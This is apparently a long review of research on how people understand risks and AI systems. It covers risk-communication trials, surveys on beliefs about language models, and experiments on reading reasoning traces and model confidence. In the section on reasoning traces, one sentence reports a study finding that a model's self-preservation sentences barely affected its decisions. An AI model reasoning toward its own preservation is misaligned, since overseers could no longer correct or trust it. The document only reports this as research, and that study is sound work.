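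Read and Morgan recruited 112 people at two US universities who had studied no physics beyond high school. Participants answered questions about field strength and distance before and after seeing a graph or a picture with either more or less text. They understood the effect of distance better than a control group that received no explanation, so a short message can correct a specific false belief about a quantity.

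The study does not show that the method produces better messages than other approaches, because the control group received nothing. The researchers tested people's knowledge but did not measure whether they worried less about distant lines or changed their minds about where to live. Knowing which houses have weak fields might well affect such decisions.

### Better decisions without better test scores

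The trial that measured behaviour concerned sexually transmitted disease among adolescent girls. Its designers first interviewed young women about their sexual decisions. *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* (Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) reports that most interviewees could not identify the points before sex at which they might have made a choice, and felt they had little power even where they could see one. Many also thought of behaviour as either risky or safe, and some saw no point in using condoms because condoms do not reduce the risk to zero. The interviewees knew much less about other infections than about HIV.

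The resulting video, *What Could You Do?*, addressed each of these findings. It showed risk moving up and down a scale to make the point that reducing a risk is worthwhile even if some remains. It sorted infections into viral and bacterial and explained which can be cured. It also told stories about couples, and at four points in each story the viewer chose what the female character would do next. If the viewer chose a way of avoiding risk, the video paused for 30 seconds so that she could rehearse how she would handle the situation herself.

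Downs, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk*, randomly assigned 300 urban girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content, or commercially available brochures. The girls used their materials again after one, three and six months. The book was what Boase and colleagues call a content-matched control, a comparison message that gives the same facts in another form. Boase and colleagues found no other control of this kind in the 12 studies.

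The girls answered 40 true-false questions about reproductive health and 15 multiple-choice questions about eight diseases, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. But the girls given the video were more likely to report complete abstinence in the first three months, and they reported fewer condom failures in the next three. After six months, fewer of them reported being diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease.

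Some of this evidence is weak. The difference in abstinence did not last beyond three months, and the groups did not differ significantly in some other behaviours, including condom use. Researchers who examine several behaviours over several periods can expect an occasional significant difference by chance. The study also relied on the girls' own reports of their behaviour and diagnoses. Laboratory tests for chlamydia showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

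Later accounts make the laboratory result sound firmer than it was. Boase and colleagues write that clinical testing found girls in the control groups were twice as likely to have a disease. The 2015 abstract by Downs and colleagues reports that the video reduced chlamydia infection, although they conceded that the trial was too small for its clinical tests to detect a difference reliably. In a follow-up analysis of one subgroup, African American participants, they found that confirmed diagnoses fell by more than half. That result is better treated as a hypothesis for another trial.

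If the differences in behaviour were real, one explanation can lead to better decisions than another without producing better test scores. A researcher who had measured only knowledge would have concluded that the video was no better than the book or the brochures. One plausible reason is that the girls mainly struggled to recognise a choice in time and to know what to say, and a true-false test measures neither. Similarly, a radiologist might correctly answer that her tool does not learn from corrections and still skim the base of the skull on a busy shift. Practice on scans might help her more than further written explanation.

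The trial is weaker support for choosing content by the method. The book had the same content as the video, so the content cannot explain why the video did better. *Video Intervention to Increase Perceived Self-Efficacy for Condom Use* (Downs, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difference to video as a medium. The pauses for rehearsal may also have mattered, and if so, the method contributed, because the interviews revealed that young women needed to practise. To test whether targeted content beats generic content, researchers would have to present both in the same form, for instance as two videos of equal length with the same opportunities to rehearse.

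### Trials since the review

In 2011 the Carnegie Mellon group remade the video as *Seventeen Days*, with a more diverse cast and more about pregnancy and birth control. *Evaluation of Seventeen Days in Ohio, Pennsylvania, and West Virginia* (Eichner, Salaway and colleagues, 2015) reports on a later, much larger trial with 1,317 sexually active girls and young women aged 14 to 19 at 20 clinics. A computer randomly assigned each participant to *Seventeen Days* or to a video about safe driving.

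The video had no detectable effect on behaviour. Six months later, 37% of the *Seventeen Days* group and 38% of the driving group reported that they had either abstained or always used a condom in the past three months. The groups also did not differ significantly in abstinence, pregnancy or infection. This result is more discouraging than if the video had only matched a good book on the subject, because the driving video contained nothing that should reduce the risk of infection.

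The trial had serious flaws. Only 674 participants, 51%, completed the six-month survey, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,628 for a good chance of detecting an effect on behaviour. A rough 95% confidence interval from the figures above runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the driving video to 6 in favour of *Seventeen Days*, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also had to fill in a laborious calendar of their sexual activity. About 150 of the 674 reported sex but not whether they had used protection, and the evaluators assumed they had not. A programming error overwrote some answers from the start of the study.

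Many participants did not see the whole message either. Clinic waits were shorter than the researchers had expected, and internet connections were poor. Only 61% of the *Seventeen Days* group finished the 35 minutes of core material, and nobody opened the optional segment on birth control choices. But 82% of those whose behaviour the evaluators analysed had watched all the core material, so incomplete viewing probably does not fully explain the result.

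The audience may also explain part of the difference between the trials. The US government's page on the programme, *Seventeen Days*, describes the participants in the first trial as mostly African American patients at an urban clinic. Eichner and colleagues report that in the second trial, 58% of those who completed the six-month survey were white, and many of the clinics were rural. A message designed to fill gaps in one audience's understanding may miss the gaps in another's, so following the method would mean interviewing the new audience first.

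In the second trial, *Seventeen Days* did change one belief. Downs and colleagues measured participants' confidence that they could obtain condoms and that they could insist on using them, on separate scales from 3 to 15. Confidence about obtaining condoms rose from 12.25 to 13.00 in the *Seventeen Days* group and from 12.24 to 12.48 in the driving group, a small but statistically significant difference. Confidence about insisting on them did not improve relative to the driving group.

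At the start of the study, participants who were more confident about insisting on condoms were more likely to report using them, whereas confidence about obtaining them did not predict use. The video therefore seems to have changed the belief that mattered less. Surveying people before writing a message can reveal such associations, which help check whether a gap bears on the decision but do not prove that changing the belief would change behavior.

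In Carnegie Mellon University's *Empowering Teen Girls* (2020), Julie Downs, one of the video's developers, says of its outcomes that "we see a reduction in unprotected sex", but the 2015 evaluation does not support this.

Since the review, some other projects have published early steps of the method but no trial of the finished message. For *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, Berg, Shortt and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people about how they made sense of the science of COVID-19. *Communicating Arsenic's Risks* describes how a team used an expert model to build a website while still studying what the public believed.

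White, Boase and two colleagues (2016) did carry the method through to a trial, on the risks and benefits of eating mussels, in *Testing a new communication about food risk and benefit*. They first surveyed the public and found that misconceptions were strongest among people aged 18 to 30 on lower incomes. They then tested the message only on this group. The 658 participants read either the new message or one of three BBC texts of similar length, about historical carvings of mussels, how to prepare mussels, or a pollution incident in shellfish waters.

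Immediately afterwards, readers of the new message knew more about mussels, were less uncertain and had more positive attitudes than readers of any other text. They also intended to eat more mussels in the next six months than readers of the carvings or cooking texts did, but readers of the pollution story had equally strong intentions. White and colleagues suggest that the story reassured them by describing an early warning that had stopped the harvest in time. If so, a story about a working safety system affected intentions as much as a message designed using interviews and a survey.

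A week later, 231 of the participants answered again. Those who had read the new mussels message still knew more, but their attitudes and intentions no longer differed from those of the other groups. Only about a third of the sample remained, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Tests of explanations for overseers should still measure the overseers' decisions again after some time at work, because a knowledge test alone would have made the mussels message look like a lasting success.

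## Interviews and surveys on how people think AI systems work

The designers of the radon brochures could use settled physics as the expert account to compare with laypeople's beliefs. For AI systems, researchers have to establish both what specialists know and what everyone else believes. Much of their recent work concerns *large language models*, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

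### What specialists know about language models

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, offers a small working model of these systems. He traces common misunderstandings to four distinctions that people blur:

- *Training and the deployed system.* A company trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, trains it further to give useful answers, and then freezes it. People use a product built around the frozen model, which may add instructions, filters, web search and other tools.
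- *Distribution and sample.* The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product picks one by a rule that its designers choose. Any single answer is one draw out of many.
- *Three kinds of memory.* The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training text. The context is the text that the model is currently processing, such as the conversation so far. Products may also keep external stores, such as user profiles and logs, and insert parts of them into later prompts.
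- *Competence and agency.* A system can do a task well without having beliefs, wishes or intentions.

Lin counts a claim as a misconception if it ignores one of these distinctions and invites a wrong conclusion about the system. He describes six, each with something true in it:

| Claim | What is true in it | What it blurs | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training consists largely of predicting the next token | Training and deployed system | Dismissing what a product with tools can do |
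| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns patterns from a vast body of text | Distribution and sample | Thinking that bland answers are inevitable |
| It only repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Kinds of memory | Treating every output as copied |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, but products may store data | Kinds of memory | Relying on learning that never happened, or ignoring stored data |
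| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate, removable filters do exist | Training and deployed system | Thinking that fine-tuning is reversible and costs nothing |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Competence and agency | Treating the system as a person, or underrating it |

Some people think a chatbot learns from their conversations and comes to know them, while others think it produces every reply in isolation. Both are partly right, because the model's weights stay fixed during use, but the product may save what a user wrote and insert it into a later prompt. Someone who doesn't distinguish the weights from the saved text may rely on learning that never took place, or may use a product as though it kept nothing. Lin would ask where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, instead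 of whether the model remembers. He wants designers to make each layer of memory explicit and auditable.

The radiologist's error fits this scheme, although her tool reads scans rather than text. The hospital's records kept every correction she made, and she assumed that the corrections had also changed the tool's weights. An accurate explanation would tell her that her corrections are saved but do not change how the tool reads the next scan.

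*Fine-tuning* is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and people's ratings of the model's output. It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it can affect what the model gets right as well as what it refuses. According to Lin, people commonly think of fine-tuning as a thin layer of politeness and refusals over a neutral core. But the model wasn't neutral before fine-tuning, since its training text already had biases and omissions. Companies also put separate filters around models, and can sometimes remove them without retraining anything. People who confuse fine-tuning with filtering may assume that anyone can undo it without any downside. Lin recommends testing a fine-tuned model for lost abilities and shifted values, and documenting the fine-tuning separately from the filters.

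Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A company that ran the downloaded model to avoid those filters would still get refusals, because the developers also trained censorship into the weights. Independent groups have since reduced the refusals by further training or by editing the weights, and they report that the model kept most of its abilities. Lin concludes that the censorship is neither a detachable mask nor a fixed essence. That seems fair, but the case supports the misconception more than his taxonomy suggests, because people did reverse much of the training with only a modest loss of ability.

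Lin's taxonomy is useful, but it is one author's synthesis for evaluators, designers and policymakers in general, rather than an influence diagram that several specialists built around a particular decision. In another synthesis, *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) emphasise that these systems are superhuman at some tasks and fail badly at others, and argue that people misjudge them by treating them like conventional software or human teammates. An overseer would probably benefit more from knowing which tasks the systems fail at than from Lin's four distinctions, which do not identify those tasks.

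It can also be hard to say what counts as a mistake without knowing what decision the belief will inform. Lin criticises the American Psychological Association for warning authors and reviewers that the organisation running a generative AI service will likely have access to what they enter. He objects that the warning treats products with very different storage rules alike. But the warning seems a sensible default for a reviewer deciding whether to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, and a panel that started from that decision might well have kept it.

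Lin also does not report how common each misconception is. He cites studies of users for some of them but none for the belief about fine-tuning, and he did not find that belief in the publishers' policies he examined. It may be widespread among engineers and almost unknown among radiologists, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

### Searching, looking up and citing

Lin does cite research on one confusion, between generating text and searching for it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Asked what an AI system is doing when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% gave the answer that the analysis counts as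 correct, that the system guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using a chatbot apparently does little to correct these beliefs.

The scoring is somewhat doubtful, though, because a respondent who understood how chatbots work had no good option. Guessing the next word is an accurate description of the mechanism, but someone who takes it for the whole story holds the first of Lin's misconceptions. A chatbot that searches the web before answering does look things up, though not in the way the survey's wording suggests. The analysis's conclusion that half the public does not know AI can make things up is also doubtful, because it is based on only 51% choosing the right meaning of "hallucination". That question tests knowledge of a technical term, and some of those who got it wrong may have caught a chatbot inventing things many times.

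Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by "looking things up." In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman and colleagues asked people about a chatbot that can use other tools to find information. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) reports that the sample was 24 people at a large international technology company. According to a summary in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), many expected the chatbot to follow rigid rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup. They also expected its answers to come from retrieved information rather than training data, and when the stakes were high, they wanted to know the sources before trusting an answer.

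Whether it is wrong to believe that a chatbot searches the web depends on the product. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at a London university use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students most often thought that Copilot ran a web search on their prompt and summarised the results. This is roughly correct, because Copilot bases its answers on a Bing search. Warning these students that chatbots do not search the web would have made their mental models less accurate.

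Their more serious mistakes were in how they used the answers. They knew about hallucinations, but when they asked factual questions, a citation to any site usually reassured them, and few felt any need to open it. One student, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, trusted a link because it seemed to come from a branch of the National Health Service. The page advertised training in how to talk to people in distress, and the training's name included the word "thyme". The student discovered this only when the interviewer asked what the page was about. The student then began to have doubts, but still thought the claims in the answer were right because they sounded logical.

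The students also said they would check anything important, often with the same search engines they believed Copilot used. They had not concluded from this that such a check is not independent. Explaining only how Copilot finds its answers would repeat what they already knew.

O'Brien and colleagues started from a list of misconceptions that about 45 software engineering researchers at a workshop had noticed among programmers. Two members of the team then looked for signs of these misconceptions in 500 coding conversations from WildChat, a public archive of chats between anonymous users and a chatbot. The chatbot could not browse the web, run code or recall earlier conversations, so a request for any of these suggested a false belief. The team identified 50 conversations with a likely misconception. In 20, users appeared to assume that the chatbot had web access, for instance by giving it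 a link to a dataset. In 14, they asked for checks that require running the program, such as those needed to remove every error. In four they asked the chatbot to run code, and in four they referred to an earlier session.

These labels are not very reliable. When three other authors labelled a sample of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels was only 0.43 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who pastes in a link may just be testing what the chatbot can do. Logs also contain evidence only of beliefs that show in what people type. A programmer who thinks the assistant has been learning her habits has no reason to mention it, and neither does the radiologist.

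### Storing and learning

Lin cites a 2025 study of agent memory by Jones and colleagues for the claim that users misunderstand what AI products store. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports similar confusion in interviews. Some participants thought a chatbot's memory lasts for a single conversation, others that it is part of the training data, and others that it actively processes information. Many admitted they did not know. Some people who hold the single-conversation view start a new chat to reset a chatbot that is stuck on a bad instruction. That works if the product keeps nothing between chats, but it may not work otherwise.

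People also disagree about where their data goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 American chatbot users go through the steps of booking a hotel with Gemini and with ChatGPT, then draw the path of their information. For Gemini, some drew the chatbot as central to handling the booking, some as a way to reach Google, and some as Google itself. Other drawings showed the data going from the user through the chatbot to the booking service, and left out the company that runs the chatbot. Participants had simpler and more uniform pictures of ChatGPT, which used another company's booking service, and they trusted it more. Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because people usually trust outside companies less. Leaving a company out of their picture seems to have made people less worried, although their data was no safer.

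In focus groups for *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that laypeople form their ideas of how AI systems work by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own sessions with chatbots, and comparing the systems with familiar objects. The term "machine learning" could easily suggest a machine that keeps learning. One student in Seymour and colleagues' study supposed that Copilot taught itself from other users' ratings of its answers. Others complained that it did not learn about them the way TikTok does, so even this group of 20 did not share a single belief about learning that an explanation could correct.

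Researchers can easily collect large numbers of comparisons between AI and familiar things. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted about 11,800 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 4% of answers compared AI to a child that learns and grows, and 2% to an animal, often one in training. Comparisons to search engines became less common over the period, while those to assistants, teachers, friends and children became more common.

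Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. The metaphors and their scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence helped predict how much people trusted AI (*r*² = 0.21).

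Metaphors are limited evidence of people's mental models. The researchers told participants that accuracy was not the goal, and someone who compares AI to a child may mean that it learns from its users, that it makes silly mistakes, or that it needs watching. An overseer would act quite differently depending on which of these they believed. The metaphors are more useful for suggesting questions, as the early interviews about power lines were.

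In *How It Works* (2007), a six-week field study, Tullio and colleagues followed office workers as they used a system that estimated whether their managers were open to interruption. The workers gave up some of their early misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed much the same. Experience with a system may therefore correct people's beliefs about particular details without changing the belief that connects them.

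### Beliefs that would change an oversight decision

Most of these studies aim to describe beliefs, and most of the beliefs they describe are incomplete. To find the ones that matter for oversight, one can ask of each belief whether correcting it alone would change what the overseer does.

Many gaps fail this test. In the 2025 poll, 61% of respondents did not know that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. That is a serious gap in general education, but an overseer who learned this would still have to check the same outputs. The students in Seymour and colleagues' study had at least five theories about how Copilot chooses sources, including the number of clicks and the distance between a museum and a restaurant. An overseer who opens the sources does not need to know how Copilot chose them.

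Some of the same students thought that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. An overseer who believes this might approve a system after testing it once on each kind of case. The third of survey respondents who thought that programmers wrote the rules might do the same, because a program with written rules usually gives the same output for the same input. Telling such overseers that the same input can produce different outputs would give them a reason to test several times, without their needing to learn the mathematics of sampling.

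People's beliefs about what guarantees a correct answer also affect whether they check it. Someone who takes a citation as proof won't open the source. O'Brien et al. mention a colleague who believed that uploading a data file to a university's chatbot would prevent it from hallucinating about the data. Someone who believes this might put the chatbot's figures into a report without checking them. O'Brien et al. also cite earlier studies in which some programmers checked generated code only by asking the model to explain it, although the explanation can be wrong too.

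People sometimes blame themselves when an AI system fails. When Copilot failed to find something, students often faulted their own prompts. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) quotes a participant who said of an image generator that the prompt was at fault and the AI had tried its best. The study also found that participants' confidence did not match their understanding. Self-blame wastes a little of a private user's time, but it may lead an overseer to rewrite her prompt until the output looks right and never report the failure.

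These judgments about overseers are inferences, because hardly anybody in the samples was one in the full sense:

| Study | Participants | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Brachman and colleagues | 24 people at a technology company | Chatbot users in a workplace sample |
| Seymour and colleagues | 20 students new to Copilot | General users |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 American chatbot users | General users |
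| Li and colleagues | Laypeople in focus groups | General users |
| Cheng and colleagues | About 11,800 answers from Americans | General public |
| *How do people think AI works?* | 2,301 American adults, 42% of whom had never used a chatbot | General public |
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 45 researchers, then 500 conversations | Specialists, then anonymous users |
| Tullio and colleagues | Office workers | Users at work |

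None of these studies selected people because their job was to catch an AI system's errors on behalf of patients, customers or colleagues, although anyone who decides whether to believe a chatbot is overseeing it in a small way, and the programmers in WildChat had to accept or reject code. Professional overseers may have had training that corrected the common misconceptions. They may also have acquired others from long use, as the radiologist did, and a survey of students would miss those.

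### When the experts do not know either

One objection to comparing laypeople's beliefs with an expert model is that it treats experts as right and the public as deficient. Social scientists call this the deficit model, the idea that people disagree with experts because they lack information and will agree once they have it.

Fischhoff and the method's other developers reject that view, and they revise the expert model when the audience knows better, as in the Kenyan poultry project. The radiologist would be worth interviewing for the same reason. She had noticed where the tool fails, which its vendor may not have known and would not learn by only explaining the tool to her.

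This is a good reply, but someone still has to decide who is mistaken when the two sides differ, and specialists in language models are in a worse position to do that than radon physicists were. They can be confident about what engineers built, such as whether the weights change during use and which tools a product can call. But they can't explain many individual outputs, and they disagree about how to describe what a model does. Lin writes that these systems do not have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but then concludes that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency.

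An explanation can therefore safely correct the belief that a model's weights change overnight, but correcting the belief that the model understands its user means taking a side in an unresolved debate. An overseer needs to know how reliably the system does her particular tasks, and seldom needs that debate settled. Lin would also direct her to the question of reliability, which researchers can answer by testing the system, even if no one can explain the results.

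Experts can hold folk theories too. Lin points out that the same researcher can hold both a technical account and an informal one. The person who trusted the uploaded data file was a colleague of one of O'Brien's co-authors. Another co-author watched a developer ask a model why it had suggested some code, confident that the answer would faithfully describe how the model had reached the suggestion. An expert panel needs to back its claims with evidence about the system, because its members' credentials don't rule out such beliefs.

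Some of that evidence is hard to get from outside a company. Lin notes that when a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from training and which from filtering. The developer's own documents can also be misleading. Around February 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page about ChatGPT's memory, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had directly asked for fewer than 5% of 7,051 updates to their stored memories, and that the system had made the rest on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found nearly the same proportion, 84 requests among 2,050 memories, though it identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed some that users phrased differently.

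OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save information that it classes as useful, so the documentation was more incomplete than false. But a careful reader of the help page could conclude that ChatGPT saves only what she tells it to save. If the communicators had used that page as their expert model, they would have marked her belief as correct and another user's suspicion that ChatGPT saves things without asking as mistaken. With access to logs or a test account, they would have seen that ChatGPT does save things without asking.

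An expert model of an AI product also goes out of date. O'Brien and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an optional tool for running code in 2023 and later switched it on by default. The expectation that ChatGPT could run code, once a misconception, therefore became true. A leaflet telling programmers that chatbots cannot run code would have corrected some of its first readers but misled later ones.

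## Tests of people's beliefs against how AI systems behave

The vendor of the radiologist's tool could test her belief by asking her how a month of corrections will affect the tool's readings, then running the tool on the same scans before and after that month. If she expects a change and the readings stay the same, her belief is wrong, regardless of what experts or the tool's designers think.

Researchers have begun to test people's beliefs about language models by measuring what a model does, asking people to predict or interpret it, and scoring the difference. The choice of what to measure can affect who looks mistaken.

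### Reading a reasoning trace

Many language models write step-by-step text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. It often reads like a person thinking aloud, so overseers may treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced which later ones.

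They counted a sentence as a cause of a later one if deleting it changed the later one. Let *q* be the question, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the sentences of the trace, and *M*(…) the next sentence that the model writes after a given text. Then *s*₂ is a cause of *s*₇, for example, if

*M*(*q*, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅, *s*₆) and *M*(*q*, *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅, *s*₆)

differ in meaning. The researchers deleted each earlier sentence in turn, kept the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. A second language model rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases of change or sameness.

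The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, another model with downloadable weights, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would begin if that cause were missing.

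In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about understanding the components first

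The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the number that the target repeats. Without C, the model started writing about what to find first. It didn't need B, probably because the problem also gives the length of a sprint.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best of them scored 48%. Participants with technical degrees or more experience of AI did no better than the others, and neither did those who took longer over a question.

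Agreement among participants was not a good sign of accuracy either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these popular answers as 42%, but the rest of the paper gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, or 10 of the 25 questions, because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Pure guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

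People scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen-3. Guessing at random would score about 25%, so a score clearly below that suggests many people followed the same wrong rule. Judging by the questions Levy and colleagues published, they may have picked the sentence whose content best matched the target. In a problem about discounted glasses, the target was "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose a sentence that calculated a price, but the cause was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see."

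A sentence counts as a cause only if deleting it would change the target. If the same fact appears twice, deleting only one copy changes nothing, so neither copy counts, even if the model used both. Someone who chose B in the sprint question may therefore have been right that the model drew on that sentence. The answer was still wrong, because the instructions asked which deletion would change the target, but the score overstates the error.

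The test has other limits. Both models solved all the problems, so the traces may have mattered less than they would on hard ones. The researchers also made the models always choose the most likely next token, so that only the deletion could change the result. If two wordings are almost equally likely, a deletion with a tiny effect can change which one the model writes. The test counts that deletion as a cause, although in ordinary use the model might have written either. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that nobody can interpret a model from a single trace, and that researchers need to sample many continuations. Finally, the test examines only links between sentences, whereas an overseer usually wants to know what produced the final answer.

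Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, address the last two limits. They restart a model many times from just before and just after a reasoning step, and count how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model questioned the position of a single point raised this share from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step, in which it questioned the problem's setup, reads much the same but made no difference. In the small model they studied most closely, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the share by more than ten percentage points.

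Du and colleagues had language models, not people, try to identify these steps from the text. The models did poorly, and training helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps that trained models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55–60% mattered in traces with wrong answers, but only 8–16% did in traces with right ones. If even trained models do poorly, people probably can't learn to identify these steps by reading more carefully.

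The reasoning steps that look most revealing may also matter little. *Thought Branches* found that sentences about a model's self-preservation had only a small effect on its final decision, though an overseer who read one might well think it explained the decision.

None of this makes traces useless. *State over Tokens* (2025), a follow-up by Levy and others, holds that the text is an important part of the process that produces the answer but not a faithful explanation of it. Whether seeing a trace helps people decide which answers to accept is a separate question, which Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*

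### How sure the model is and how sure people are

Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of which answers are right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that an answer was correct. Participants made their estimates after reading the question and the model's answer with its explanation.

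The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Answers correct | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
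| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows the normal distributions of signal detection theory, 0.59 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.3 and 0.75 to a *d′* of about 1. The models' probabilities therefore contained much information that their explanations did not convey.

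People also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Few questions in the full multiple-choice set drew very low confidence from the models, but Steyvers and colleagues sampled from across the confidence range. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would therefore have guessed too high. The sampling doesn't as easily explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

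Other participants saw explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. Length shifted people's criterion without improving their sensitivity, like explanation A in the earlier invented example.

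Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was highest when an explanation began with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the responses where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it is a simulation, because nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

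In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An overseer with expertise, or with a colleague to ask, might make more use of a warning.

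Matching an explanation's wording to a model's confidence also requires a measure of confidence that tracks accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 coding tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. The models stated these forecasts themselves, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used a different measure, the models' probabilities, so a designer would have to check which measure tracks accuracy on the task at hand.

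### From one answer to the next

Overseers cannot test a system on everything, so they have to extrapolate from the outputs they have seen. Earlier research found that people extrapolate about AI much as they would about a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Raux and Dreyfuss found that an error on an easy task lowers people's estimates of an AI's accuracy more than an error on a hard one.

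*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports the largest dataset. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, a resemblance between the questions often misled them. Some became more confident that the model Llama-2 could do basic arithmetic after seeing it calculate an economic quantity correctly, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. Llama-2 also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

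This kind of extrapolation can make a more capable model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may use it for all her calculus problems. It will then make more mistakes than the first model, which she would use only for arithmetic.

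Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. Of the eight, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best when wrong answers were no worse than missed opportunities, but worst when a user would rely only on answers she thought at least 99% likely to be right. This reversal is weak evidence because the scores in the high-stakes case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and because the expectations came from a statistical model of the participants' judgments.

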